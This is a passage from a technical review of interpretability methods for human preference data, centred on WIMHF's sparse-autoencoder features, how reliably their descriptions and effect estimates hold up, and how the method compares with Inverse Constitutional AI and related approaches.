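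Movva and colleagues also use the same score to choose the best of five candidates and to test it, which slightly inflates the results. If all 32 features were meaningless and the five scores were independent, the chance that at least one feature passes would be about 12% instead of 5%. For a feature with near-average fidelity, picking the highest-scoring of five equally good candidates adds at most about 0.06. This bias is too small to explain the SAE's results, and the two comparison methods have it too.

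Fidelity can be low because the feature has no clear meaning, the description is poor, or the judge is unreliable, and the score doesn't distinguish between these causes. Movva and colleagues call the descriptions incomplete and recommend looking at pairs across a range of a feature's values before relying on its description.

### What the expert ratings add

Movva and colleagues also asked three machine learning researchers from outside the project to rate some of the descriptions. For each of five datasets, they took the ten features that individually related most strongly to the labels, then kept the 47 of these 50 that still predicted the labels when considered together. The raters judged, yes or no, whether each feature's description was interpretable and whether it was helpful. A description was interpretable if its meaning was clear and a reader could easily decide whether it applied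 to a response. It was helpful if it improved the rater's understanding of what people prefer and seemed worth exploring further.

By majority vote, all 47 were interpretable and 41 were helpful. Movva and colleagues call this a basic "sniff test", which seems right, because the raters judged each concept as worded without checking whether the wording matched the feature. If someone swapped the descriptions of two features, both would be wrong but just as clear, and a rater who trusted them might still find them helpful. A more demanding test would show researchers a description with several pairs and ask them to predict the feature's sign, as the LLM judge does. The ratings also cover only the strongest predictors among the 160 features with passing descriptions across the seven datasets.

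### How descriptions go wrong

GPT-5 describes each feature using only pairs with high values, and the feature may mean something else at lower values. For example, feature 27 might reach its highest values when one response lectures the user about carbon emissions, but have moderate values when a response discusses public transport or local food without mentioning the environment. The fidelity test partly checks for this, because its 300 pairs come from the full range of nonzero values. But a description that is accurate at high values and poor elsewhere can still pass at a fidelity of 0.18.

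Another problem is feature splitting, in which several features each cover part of one concept. The PRISM results include "doesn't mention being an AI/language model" (active in 15% of pairs), "doesn't self-identify as a conversational assistant" (9%) and "avoids the phrase 'As an AI'" (11%). None of these alone shows how often the two responses in a pair differ in whether they identify themselves as an AI.

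Features that behave differently can also have similar descriptions. On Reddit, one feature is described as "provides long, detailed explanation or personal anecdote" and another as "provides detailed multi-sentence responses with explanations". Movva and colleagues estimate that, at equal length, the first raises a comment's chance of being chosen by 29 percentage points and the second lowers it by 10. The anecdotes might explain the difference, or one of the descriptions might be wrong. Either way, anyone who read only one description would misunderstand how Reddit users respond to detailed explanations.

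Bhalla and colleagues, who study concepts that lie along curves, argue that many negative findings about SAEs come from interpreting features one at a time when they only make sense as a group. The curves could also explain why two training runs find different features, since there are many equally good ways to divide a curve into parts. Bhalla and colleagues propose grouping features that are active together unusually often or rarely. This recovered the known groups in synthetic data. They consider the method the best available for now but unreliable, because some features respond to more than one concept.

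The judge and the describer may also misread responses in similar ways, since GPT-5-mini and GPT-5 come from the same developer. Suppose a feature tracks length, but GPT-5 describes it as "gives thorough advice". If GPT-5-mini also tends to label longer answers as more thorough, its labels will correlate with the feature and the description will pass. Having people, or a model from another developer, label some of the 300 pairs would help to detect this, though people may also mistake length for thoroughness.

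### Tests against random baselines

A useful check on any description score is to compute it for features that should be meaningless. Heap and colleagues did this with Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the activations of the normal models and of copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. A language model then described 100 features from each SAE, and they tested how well it could use the descriptions to recognise text that activates the features.

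In many settings, and especially for the larger models, features from the random copies scored about as well as features from the trained models. The scores fell to near chance only in a control where each token got a new random vector every time it occurred. Heap and colleagues suggest that text already has a sparse structure, which a random network largely preserves. If so, the descriptions might be correct about the text without describing anything the network had learned. Features in the random copies tended to respond to one or a few specific tokens, whereas features in the trained models became less tied to single tokens in later layers, a difference the description scores did not reflect.

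Some earlier results were more favourable to SAEs. Heap and colleagues cite Bricken and colleagues (2023), who found that description scores separated trained one-layer models from random ones. Heap and colleagues also found a gap in their own smallest models. Another study they cite found that SAEs extracted much more structure from trained chess models than from random ones, but they doubt that chess is a good guide to language, because useful chess concepts need not be rare in the way most words are.

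This criticism matters less for preference data than for research on how models work. WIMHF is meant to describe responses, so a feature that tracks bulleted lists is useful even if a random network would also preserve that information. The warning that simple, word-level features easily earn high scores still applies.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the SAE instead of the language model. In some SAEs they fixed the encoder at random values, and in others the decoder. In a third version, the decoder's vectors could move, but only while their cosine similarity to their random starting points stayed at or above 0.8. On activations from Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, these baselines came close to fully trained SAEs:

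| Measure | Partly random SAEs | Fully trained SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Description score | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Share of variance reconstructed | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Detecting known concepts with a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Making targeted edits to the model | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that passing such tests may be necessary but is not sufficient evidence of meaningful features. However, their baselines are only partly random. When the decoder is fixed, the encoder can still learn when each feature should be active. In the third version, a unit vector with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a learned component of length 0.6, in any direction at right angles to the start. A random vector in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304-dimensional activation space typically has a similarity of only about 0.02 to any given target, so the third version can learn a great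 deal. The argument by Bhalla and colleagues could explain why descriptions of a well-trained SAE score poorly, but not why partly random SAEs score so well.

Korznikov and colleagues also built synthetic data from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. When some features were much more common than others, as in real data, SAEs reconstructed about 71% of the variance. Yet BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs, the two designs that WIMHF combines, recovered only 7–9% of the true features, nearly all of them among the most common. WIMHF has a much easier task, with 32 features for 1,536 dimensions, so these percentages probably don't apply to it. But the bias towards common features may still apply, which would make it harder to find a rare but harmful preference.

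Neither study tested SAEs on differences between responses. The closest test so far compared the SAE with embedding numbers and principal components, and fidelity did distinguish the SAE from them. A stronger test would give WIMHF an SAE with a fixed random encoder and the same threshold, then repeat the description and scoring. If the mean fidelity were near 0.33, the descriptions would depend little on what the SAE had learned about the dataset.

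### Are interpretable features more useful?

In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs across five designs, six sparsity levels and three language models. They scored each SAE's interpretability by how well an LLM judge could use feature descriptions to predict which texts activate the features. They measured usefulness by steering, which means adding a feature's direction to the model's activations while it generates text. A judge rated whether the output contained the feature's concept, still followed the instruction, and was fluent.

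The rankings of SAEs by interpretability and by usefulness for steering agreed only weakly, with a Kendall's τ of 0.298 (95% interval 0.159 to 0.419). This statistic runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. Ignoring ties, 0.298 means that the more interpretable SAE was also better for steering in about 65% of pairs.

The relationship depended on how many features were active at once. It was strongest in the sparsest SAEs, with about 50 active features per token (τ = 0.54), and had disappeared or perhaps reversed at about 520 (τ = −0.22, not significantly different from zero). It also varied by SAE design, from τ = 0.42 for JumpReLU to −0.20 for Gated (again not significant). Wang and colleagues then selected the features that most changed the model's confidence in its next token. This improved steering by 52.5% over the best earlier selection method, but the association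 with interpretability fell to about zero.

These results suggest that a good description score is a poor guide to whether changing a feature will change a model's behaviour. They don't show how useful the descriptions are for WIMHF, which uses features to explain labels, because a feature that is useless for steering could still track why people chose one response over another.

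## Testing whether a feature predicts the label

The first two stages of WIMHF produce a list of ways in which responses differ, but don't show which ones people like. In the third stage, Movva and colleagues use the labels to test separately whether each described feature predicts the label.

### The regression

For each feature, they fit a logistic regression:

P(A wins) = σ(α + β · z + γ · ℓ).

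Here z is the feature's value for the pair, ℓ is the number of words in A minus the number in B, and σ is the same function as in the Bradley-Terry formula. Movva and colleagues rescale z and ℓ so that each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Responses with more of the concept tend to win if β is positive and lose if it is negative. Movva and colleagues train the SAE on tied pairs too, but exclude them here because they have no winner.

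If β is 0.4, raising z by one standard deviation multiplies the odds that A wins by e^0.4, or 1.49. (The paper describes this as multiplying the log-odds, but the log-odds rise by 0.4.) In an even contest, this raises the odds from 1:1 to 1.49:1 and A's chance of winning from 50% to about 60%. If A already had a 90% chance, the same change would raise its odds from 9:1 to 13.4:1, but its chance to only 93%.

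The regression includes a length term because people often prefer longer responses, and many concepts take extra words to express. Without it, a feature for practical tips might predict the label only because answers with more tips are longer. The control is fairly crude, since it assumes that each extra word changes the log-odds by the same amount. It may also remove part of a feature's real effect. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, found that people in the PRISM dataset perceived longer responses as more factual and informative. If three useful tips make an answer both better and longer, the regression attributes some of their value to length.

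The regression holds only length constant, so when two features overlap, the estimated effect of each can include some of the other's. On LMArena, for example, one feature tracks refusals and another tracks the absence of sexual content. Movva and colleagues found that the second feature still predicted the label after they controlled for the first, and also after they removed the 8.8% of pairs in which a response explicitly refused. Overlap probably doesn't explain most of the strong results, because 47 of the 50 features tested jointly still predicted the labels, but it could change the size of their effects.

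### From coefficients to win rates

Coefficients are hard to interpret, so Movva and colleagues also report a win-rate difference. Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, write out the calculation in full. They drop the pairs where the feature is zero and replace z with D, which is 1 if the feature is positive and 0 if it is negative. After refitting the regression, they calculate

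Δ = average of [σ(α + β + γ · ℓ) − σ(α + γ · ℓ)]

over the remaining pairs. This is how much A's predicted chance of winning changes when A has more of the concept instead of B, with the difference in length unchanged.

Δ is the change in A's win rate between the case where B has more of a concept and the case where A does. Because the order of the responses is random, these two cases mirror each other, so at equal length a response with more of the concept wins about 50% + Δ/2 of the time. On LMArena, refusing has a Δ of −31 percentage points, so refusals win about 34.5% of the time. Subtracting the full 31 points from 50 would give 19%, but that misreads Δ as a comparison with the case where neither response refuses.

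Using only the sign of the feature also discards its size, so a response with slightly more formatting than the other counts the same as one with far more.

### What people chose

Of the 160 features with passing descriptions, 98 predict the label after a Bonferroni correction. The share ranges from 7 of 22 on LMArena to 29 of 31 on Community Alignment. Community Alignment is the largest dataset, so even small effects can reach significance there. The table gives some of the main results, and its last column is the share of pairs in which the feature isn't zero.

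| Dataset | Concept | Win-rate difference (points) | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Markdown formatting, such as headings, lists and bold | +19 | 45% |
| LMArena | Cautious, noncommittal framing | −21 | 22% |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| HH-RLHF | Direct advice instead of clarifying questions | +7 | 24% |
| HH-RLHF | Uncertainty or deflection instead of a direct answer | −14 | 23% |
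| HH-RLHF | Engages with violent or illegal requests | −14 | 9% |
| PRISM | Informative answer instead of a refusal or brief acknowledgement | +44 | 23% |
| PRISM | Won't give opinions on controversial topics | −14 | 20% |
| Community Alignment | Concrete suggestions without ethical or philosophical reframing | +36 | 24% |
| Community Alignment | Prose instead of lists | −48 | 16% |
| Reddit | Concise, direct advice | +31 | 19% |
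| Reddit | Informal language or slang | +7 | 10% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Fulfils a harmful request | −34 | 27% |
| Tulu 3 | Coherent, fluent language | +43 | 10% |

Effect sizes aren't strictly comparable across datasets. For PRISM, Movva and colleagues use only the highest- and lowest-ranked responses to each prompt, and for Reddit they use only pairs with a clear winner. Leaving out close comparisons probably makes the effects look larger.

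In most datasets, people prefer direct, on-topic answers and structured formatting. Other researchers had already found both preferences, so these results mainly serve as a check on the method.

The LMArena result on refusals is more worrying. When Movva and colleagues read the pairs with the highest values of the refusal feature, they found correct refusals of toxic requests, often paired with a response that produced the unsafe content. Users overwhelmingly chose the unsafe response, so they were not simply voting against chatbots that refuse harmless requests. Inverse Constitutional AI, a method that asks a language model to propose principles behind the labels, did not find this preference. Reversing the labels of these pairs made a reward model much safer.

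On PRISM, whose participants often discussed topics such as abortion and religion, people disliked both responses that refused to give an opinion, which lost 14 points, and responses that asserted a definitive one, which lost 8. Responses that discussed religion neutrally and stayed on topic gained 9 points.

### The same concept in different datasets

Features from separately trained SAEs can't be compared directly, so Movva and colleagues chose 12 general concepts. For 10,000 random pairs per dataset, they had GPT-5-mini judge which response showed each concept more, and calculated win-rate differences from these judgments.

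Several preferences changed direction between datasets. Flippant jokes raised a response's chance of winning on Reddit and LMArena but lowered it on HH-RLHF. The evidence on jokes comes mainly from this comparison across datasets, because Reddit's own joke feature has a win-rate difference of only 3 points. LMArena users strongly preferred an informal tone, which was the most disliked concept on PRISM. Reddit users favoured a critical stance that emphasised harms, while Community Alignment annotators disliked it.

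The datasets also differ in their questions and answers, and people may welcome a joke from a stranger on a forum but not the same joke from a chatbot. These reversals therefore don't show that Reddit users and HH-RLHF annotators have different senses of humour. Whatever their cause, they are a problem for a developer who mixes the datasets. Standard preference training doesn't model disagreement between datasets, so conflicting labels may cancel out or affect the model in unexpected ways.

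Wedgwood and colleagues compared human and model judgments on the same pairs. They combined 27,734 pairs from Community Alignment, LMArena and PRISM, trained one SAE on them, and collected verdicts from GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model agreed with the human label in about 70% of pairs. The win-rate difference for fulfilling harmful or inappropriate requests instead of refusing was about six points lower for GPT-5.1 and Claude than for people. A developer who replaced human annotators with either of these two models would get data somewhat more favourable to refusals.

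Wedgwood and colleagues also tested GPT-5.1 on Reddit questions about law and academia, where it agreed with the Reddit label only about 30% of the time. They interpret this as a difference in taste. But two judges whose choices were unrelated would agree on about half of the pairs, so 30% means that GPT-5.1 systematically preferred the comments Reddit users rejected. Accidentally reversed Reddit labels could also produce this result, since they would turn the 70% agreement seen on the main dataset into 30%. This is only a suspicion, but the Reddit results need checking because reversed labels would also flip the sign of every human win-rate difference.

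### How much the features explain

Movva and colleagues predicted the labels from all 32 features to see how much the features explain together. The table compares the result with those of the linear classifier on embeddings and the Llama-3.2-3B reward model.

| Dataset | SAE features (AUC) | Embeddings (AUC) | Reward model (AUC) | SAE's share of the reward model's gain over chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
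| LMArena | 0.700 | 0.712 | 0.716 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.674 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.711 | 0.769 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.770 | 0.833 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.647 | 0.789 | 30% |
| Mean | 0.672 | 0.703 | 0.766 | 67% |

On LMArena, the SAE gains 0.200 over chance and the reward model gains 0.216, so the SAE's gain is 93% of the reward model's. The 67% is the average of the five shares. Dividing the SAE's average gain by the reward model's average gain gives 65%.

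The embedding column helps show why the SAE falls short of the reward model. On HH-RLHF, the gap is 0.202. About 0.06 of this is lost when the SAE reduces the embedding difference to a few features. The other 0.142 comes from information that a linear classifier can't get from the response embeddings, perhaps including whether a response is correct for its prompt. Adding interaction terms with the prompt recovers only 0.027 of that 0.142. On Reddit, the two losses are about equal, so a larger SAE might help more there.

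A better model might predict the labels more accurately than the reward model, which trained for one epoch. On Community Alignment, a model with 8 billion parameters was correct on 68.7% of pairs and the 3-billion model on 68.6%, so model size alone doesn't seem to limit accuracy. Much of the remaining error probably comes from disagreement between annotators, or from choices that the same person would make differently on another day.

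A high share also doesn't mean the explanation is right. On LMArena, where the share is 93%, the features predict labels almost as well as the reward model does. If both rely on a property that merely accompanies what people care about, their predictions will agree, but the explanation will give the wrong reason for people's preferences.

### Comparing features with people's explanations

Some Community Alignment annotators explained why they chose a response. WIMHF doesn't use these explanations, so Movva and colleagues used them as an independent check. For 5,000 random pairs, they gave GPT-5 the explanation and descriptions of the pair's four most active features, and asked whether the annotator had mentioned any of those features. In one match, the annotator liked a bike route because the list format made it easier to read, and the top feature corresponded to lists.

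At least one of the four active features matched in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for four random inactive features. The baseline is high because GPT-5 has four chances to find a match and some descriptions are broad, such as "concrete, practical suggestions". If the four chances were independent, each active feature would match about 21% of the time and each inactive one about 10%.

This is good evidence that the features track differences people notice. It is weaker evidence that WIMHF has the direction right, because Movva and colleagues told GPT-5 to ignore direction. If the feature is "does not discuss AI" and the annotator loved the discussion of AI, that counts as a match. A match also doesn't show that the feature caused the choice, because people tend to explain a choice by describing how the chosen response stood out, which is also what active features describe.

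Chen and colleagues found another reason for caution in PRISM, where participants rated how important attributes such as helpfulness or factuality had been to each choice. These importance ratings tracked how well participants thought the response had done on the attribute (a standardised association of 0.55), but had little relation to a text measure designed to capture it (0.03). The text measures were often poor, so this doesn't prove that people misreport their reasons. Concrete comments were more useful, since participants who asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave length less weight in their ratings.

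### Why sustainability loses

In Community Alignment, responses that emphasise sustainability have a win-rate difference of −34 points. Movva and colleagues attribute this to irrelevance, as with the beginner's website. In another pair, a user wanted stylish outfits for a formal event, and the rejected answer opened by recommending rented or second-hand clothes for environmental reasons. A dislike of environmentalism seems a less likely explanation, because 75% of the annotators identify as centrist or left-leaning.

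The way the dataset was made helps explain why this happens so often. The model was instructed to express diverse values, and bringing up the environment is an easy way to do that, whether or not the user asked about it. The topic and its irrelevance then occur together, so the regression can't show which of the two people are rejecting.

The average can be misleading. Suppose the environment is irrelevant in 90% of the pairs where the feature is active, and the environmental answer wins 30% of those. In the other 10%, the topic is relevant and the environmental answer wins 60%. Overall it wins 33%, a win-rate difference of −34 points. A developer who saw only this difference would conclude that people dislike environmental content, even though they usually prefer it when it is relevant.

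Other results from the same dataset support the explanation. Reversing the sign of features such as "doesn't emphasize tech solutions" shows that answers lose 20 points for emphasising community ties, 19 for emphasising technology and 14 for an economic framing. Annotators are more likely to dislike answers that force a theme onto an unrelated question than to dislike all of these subjects. One annotator also praised a restaurant recommendation for its local, sustainable ingredients.

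A more direct test would be to have a judge rate how relevant each response is to its prompt, then add the difference between the paired responses' ratings to the regression as a second control. If irrelevance explains the sustainability coefficient, the coefficient should shrink towards zero. Movva and colleagues don't report such a test, so their explanation is based on reading examples.

### Who wrote the response

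Another possible confound is which model wrote each response, and WIMHF doesn't control for it. This matters most for datasets such as PRISM, which has responses from 21 models. Headings there might predict the label only because stronger models use more of them.

Chen and colleagues used 12 features, computed directly from the text, to analyse 29,347 PRISM responses that participants had rated from 1 to 100. Their regression has a separate constant for each conversation, so it compares only responses to the same prompt, rated by the same person. It also has constants for the model that wrote the response and for the response's position on the screen, so it controls for these too.

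With these controls, an increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with 5.6 more rating points, and a similar increase in lists and headings with 1.9 more. Refusals and AI disclaimers were associated with 2.1 fewer. So authorship doesn't fully explain the effects of formatting and refusal on PRISM. But model and position alone explained 19.5% of the variation in ratings within conversations, and adding all 12 features raised this to only 25.6%.

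In later turns, participants compared two responses from the same model, which removes differences between models. The effect of length fell to 1.8 points and that of refusal language to −0.8. The weights learned from first turns predicted the preferred response in 54.8% of these pairs, slightly better than chance.

One WIMHF result on PRISM may come largely from a single model. The feature for answering only "yes" is active in 3% of pairs and has a win-rate difference of −32 points. Chen and colleagues removed 670 responses of fewer than three words from their own analysis and found that most were one-word outputs from one model. People may well dislike one-word answers, but the difference could also reflect other problems with that model.

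### Mistaking complete answers for good reasoning

*Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (Nagilla, Manta and colleagues, 2026) tests whether SAE features can distinguish good reasoning from bad. Its labels are automatic rewards instead of human preferences, but the problem it reports could arise in preference data too.

They started with attempts at reasoning problems from a reinforcement learning run, each with a reward between −1 and 3. They labeled 1,000 attempts with rewards of at least 2 "good" and 1,000 with rewards of at most 0.5 "bad". They trained an SAE with 16,384 features on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B as it processed these texts.

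Nagilla and colleagues measured separation with the silhouette score, which is near 0 when two groups overlap and near 1 when they form distinct clusters. The score was 0.005 with all features. It rose to 0.79 after they kept only the features that individually separated the groups and projected these onto a map with a method called UMAP. A high score was to be expected, because they had used the labels to pick the features and then measured the separation on the same data.

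They then tried to separate the groups without using the model's activations:

| What the classifier uses | AUC |
|---|---|
| Word and phrase frequencies | 0.84 |
| The same, without digits, answer wording or formatting cues | 0.83 |
| Length, a closed reasoning section and a boxed final answer | 0.70 |
| Length only | 0.60 |

Among the good attempts, 99% had a boxed final answer, compared with 69% of the bad ones. All of the good attempts closed their reasoning section, compared with 83% of the bad ones. The median length was 1,211 words for good attempts and 453 for bad ones. Nagilla and colleagues conclude that the features mostly track whether the model produced a complete solution, and that it would be a mistake to call them "reasoning features".

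They also ran an SAE that other researchers had trained on ordinary text. It barely separated the groups, with a silhouette of 0.02 even after they selected the 50 features that differed most between the groups. This suggests that the 0.79 came from fitting their particular 2,000 texts.

There is strong evidence that the features don't isolate reasoning, but weaker evidence that completeness is the main alternative explanation. Removing the answer wording and formatting cues hardly changed the word-frequency classifier's performance, so vocabulary must carry other information, perhaps about the type of problem or even the reasoning. The 0.70 for the three structural cues is also uncertain, with a reported spread of ±0.20, and all the results come from single runs.

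It would be useful to run a similar check for WIMHF by predicting the labels from length, formatting, authorship and whether the response is complete, then measuring how much the SAE features add. Length alone would predict the labels poorly on HH-RLHF, where Kirin found that picking the longer reply matched the label in only 51.8% of pairs. Completeness might matter more in Tulu 3 and PRISM, where the largest effects are for coherent language and for informative answers instead of refusals or brief acknowledgements.

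### Preferences that differ between annotators

A single coefficient for each feature describes an average annotator. In Community Alignment, Movva and colleagues could also see who labelled each pair, so they gave each annotator a separate slope:

P(A wins) = σ(α + β_a · z + γ · ℓ), where β_a ~ N(β, τ²).

β_a is the slope for annotator a. The slopes follow a normal distribution around the average β, and τ is their standard deviation. A large τ means that people disagree about the feature.

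Movva and colleagues estimate τ by fitting a regression for each annotator and using the standard errors of the slopes to remove sampling noise from the variation between them. This correction is needed because each person labels a limited number of pairs, so the estimated slopes would differ by chance even if everyone had identical preferences. When they split the annotators into two halves, the ranking of features by τ was similar in both (a rank correlation of 0.77).

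| Feature | Average slope β | Spread τ | Annotators with the opposite preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose instead of lists | −0.37 | 0.42 | 18% |
| Emphasises sustainability | −0.28 | 0.22 | 10% |
| Cultural or spiritual reflections instead of practical details | −0.26 | 0.21 | 11% |
| Concrete suggestions without ethical reframing | +0.39 | 0.22 | 4% |

Movva and colleagues report the 18%, and the other percentages are calculated from a normal distribution with the rounded values of β and τ. For prose, a slope of zero is 0.88 standard deviations above the average, so nearly one annotator in five has a positive slope and prefers prose, even though it has the most negative win-rate difference in the dataset. A reward model that learns only the average preference would serve these people badly.

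The slopes for sustainability also differ by political group and by country. People with different politics react differently to the same kind of answer, so irrelevance can't fully explain sustainability's average of −34 points.

### Using these differences to personalize

Movva and colleagues then tested whether annotator-specific slopes improve predictions. They fitted a general model on people who had labelled relatively few pairs. For each of the more active annotators, they used between 1 and 16 conversations to adjust only the general model's slope for prose versus lists. The adjustment started from zero and grew only as far as the person's labels supported. With 16 conversations, AUC on the annotator's other conversations improved by up to 1.1%. When only a few conversations were available, choosing those whose responses differed most in their use of prose or lists helped.

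Adjusting one named feature lets the developer choose what to personalize. Indulging a preference for paragraphs is harmless, but learning someone's political preferences could trap them in an echo chamber. An ordinary personalized reward model might predict choices better, though it would be harder to tell which preferences it had learned.

Chen and colleagues had less success on PRISM. They found stable differences between people, especially in how much they valued length. But when they estimated each person's slopes separately from two halves of that person's conversations, the two sets of estimates had an average correlation of only 0.02. Simulations with real differences of the estimated size gave similarly low correlations, so the likely problem is too little data per person. The best source of personal information improved accuracy by 0.13 percentage points from 65.8%. Replacing the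 general model with a better one, without any personal information, improved it by 1.11 points.

The amount of data probably explains much of the contrast. According to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduced Community Alignment, the median annotator completed 26 conversations in that dataset, compared with 6 in PRISM. Movva and colleagues also adjusted only the feature on which people disagreed most, while Chen and colleagues tried to learn a person's weights on many features at once. Movva and colleagues say that even Community Alignment has too little data per person to learn that many weights.

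*Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) instead uses 20 smaller reward models, called experts, that each specialise in certain kinds of conversation. One expert, for example, mostly handles requests for advice on personal, professional or academic problems. On a large mixture of preference data, the system reached 83.78% accuracy, compared with 83.52% for a single reward model. This small gain suggests that a reward model can be divided into parts people can describe without losing accuracy.

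## Other ways to find the differences, and how they compare

WIMHF trains an SAE, describes its features and tests them against the labels. A simpler approach is to show a language model some preference pairs and ask why the preferred responses were chosen. Comparing the two helps show what the SAE adds.

### Asking a language model for principles

In constitutional AI, developers write a list of principles, called a constitution, and a language model uses it to judge responses. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, reverse this process. They start from existing judgments and look for a short list of principles that lets a language model reproduce them. Their method, ICAI, has five steps:

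1. A language model sees a pair and its label, and proposes principles that would explain the choice. For the Rome pair, these might include "select the response that is easier to scan" and "select the response without environmental advice".
2. An embedding model turns the principles into vectors, and a clustering algorithm groups similar ones.
3. ICAI keeps one principle from each group at random.
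4. A language model applies each remaining principle to the pairs, voting for the first response, the second, or "not relevant".
5. ICAI drops principles that are relevant to fewer than 10% of pairs or that don't help to reproduce the labels. It ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect votes and keeps the top few.

Findeis and colleagues test a constitution by having a language model read the whole list and label new pairs. On AlpacaEval, a dataset of 648 pairs that four people each labelled, GPT-4o did about as well with a constitution as without one. This reveals little, because GPT-4o's own labels already match most of the human ones. They therefore reversed all the human labels, derived a constitution from 65 pairs and tested it on 65 others. GPT-4o matched 66% of the reversed labels with the constitution and 27% without it. However, reversing the labels GPT-4o gave without the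 constitution would have matched 73%. A constitution can evidently override a judge's default preferences, but this result doesn't show that it conveys more than "pick the worse answer".

Their test on arbitrary preferences is more informative. They made 30 pairs that followed three rules on which a language model should have no strong view, such as preferring cats to dogs. The constitutions improved agreement with the labels and often came close to the original rules.

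### From principles to decisions

*Beyond Preferences* (2026) argues that labels alone don't determine ICAI's principles, which is the same ambiguity as in the Rome pair. ICAI's fourth step helps because a principle that explains only one pair will do badly on the others. But like WIMHF's regression, it can't separate two properties that always occur together.

*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, by Clifford, Amir and colleagues, including Findeis (2026), raises a different problem. A constitution may favour both thorough and concise answers without indicating which matters more. The paper compares an LLM judge that reads the whole constitution with a majority vote of its principles. Across three datasets and six model setups, the two methods gave the same verdict on 73.4% of pairs on average. The judge matched 64.5% of the original labels and the majority vote 60.7%.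 If their errors were unrelated, they would agree on about 53% of pairs, so the two methods tend to make the same errors. But for more than a quarter of pairs, the verdict depends on which method is used to combine the principles.

Clifford and colleagues also tried an improved version, ICAI+, which discards weak principles early and rewrites mediocre ones using examples where they fail. Agreement between the judge and the majority vote rose to 78.4%, and the majority vote became nearly as accurate as the judge (64.6% against 65.5%).

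Models also interpret the same principle differently. When two models both considered a principle relevant to a pair, they voted for the same response 73.0% of the time, compared with 80.5% for repeated votes by one model. WIMHF avoids the problem of combining principles because a regression can give each feature an explicit weight, but it is still subject to differences in interpretation because only GPT-5-mini checks its descriptions.

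### WIMHF against ICAI

Movva and colleagues ran ICAI on five datasets, using its published code and settings, and took the top ten features from each method. They fitted a separate regression for each method, with its ten features and a length control, and then put all 20 features into one joint regression. The table shows how many features significantly predicted the label.

| Dataset | WIMHF, separate | ICAI, separate | WIMHF, joint | ICAI, joint |
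|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 7 | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| Community Alignment | 9 | 5 | 7 | 1 |
| HH-RLHF | 9 | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 8 | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| Reddit | 10 | 4 | 9 | 3 |
| Total out of 50 | 43 | 28 | 34 | 21 |

WIMHF did better overall, but each method found something the other missed. On PKU-SafeRLHF, ICAI contributed twice as many significant features to the joint regression as WIMHF. ICAI's principles tended to be broad, such as "addresses the user's request with creativity and clarity". ICAI missed LMArena users' preferences for unsafe responses and Markdown, and it missed the dislike of sustainability and luxury recommendations on Community Alignment.

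ICAI's ranking may explain some of these omissions. In 1,000 pairs, a broad principle that applies to 80% of pairs and is right in 55% of those would get 440 right and 360 wrong, for a net score of 80. A principle against emphasising sustainability would apply to about 13% of Community Alignment pairs and be right in about 67% of those, for a net score of 44. WIMHF ranks features by the size of β, which depends less on how often a feature is active. If both features took only the values −1, 0 and 1, β would be about 0.18 for the broad principle and 0.26 for sustainability, reversing the order. A different ranking rule might let ICAI keep more specific principles.

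The comparison also tests different things for the two methods. ICAI's feature values come from a language model applying the principle, so the regression tests the principle as worded. WIMHF's values come from the SAE, so a feature can predict the label even if the feature's description is poor. It would be fairer to have the same model annotate the pairs using both ICAI's principles and WIMHF's descriptions. Counting significant features also doesn't show how well each list as a whole predicts the labels.

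### Twenty-one categories of preference

In *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025) also asked a language model to explain choices, but on a much larger scale. They took 18,319 single-turn English conversations from LMArena (then called Chatbot Arena) and had GPT-4o list reasons for each user's choice, which produced 4,469 distinct preferences. They then had GPT-4o group these into 230 categories and kept the 21 that appeared in at least 1% of the data. The most common were clarity (48% of pairs), thoroughness (39%), accuracy (29%) and conciseness (15%).

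More than 89% of GPT-4o's 4,469 phrases belong to the 21 categories. The paper describes this as capturing more than 89% of "preference variation across individuals", but the figure doesn't measure how much of people's choices the categories explain.

They also recruited 50 people to check the reasons. Each rater saw 20 pairs, was told which response someone had preferred, and selected any reasons that might explain the choice. The six options were a detailed reason that GPT-4o had written for that pair, four reasons from wider pools, and "other reason(s)". Raters selected the reason written for the pair more than 70% of the time and "other reason(s)" 8.35% of the time. Vodrahalli and colleagues infer that the 21 categories cover over 90% of real human preferences.

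This goes beyond the evidence. The raters judged detailed reasons, at least one of which was written for the specific pair they saw, and never had to choose among the 21 categories. They were also explaining someone else's choice. The low rate for "other reason(s)" shows that people found GPT-4o's explanations plausible, but those explanations could still be wrong.

The method also collects only reasons that favour the winner. If rejected answers were just as clear as chosen ones, GPT-4o could still cite clarity in half the pairs. Reversing the labels and asking again would show how often it cites clarity for the losing answer. The categories are a useful vocabulary for describing preferences, but without this check the percentages don't establish that clarity predicts which answer wins.

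The categories can still reveal differences that an overall ranking hides. When Vodrahalli and colleagues ranked models using only the pairs they had tagged with conciseness, GPT-3.5 came first and GPT-4 third, although GPT-4 was the best model overall. PaLM 2 fell from sixth place to fourteenth.

### PCA and SAEs, with and without labels

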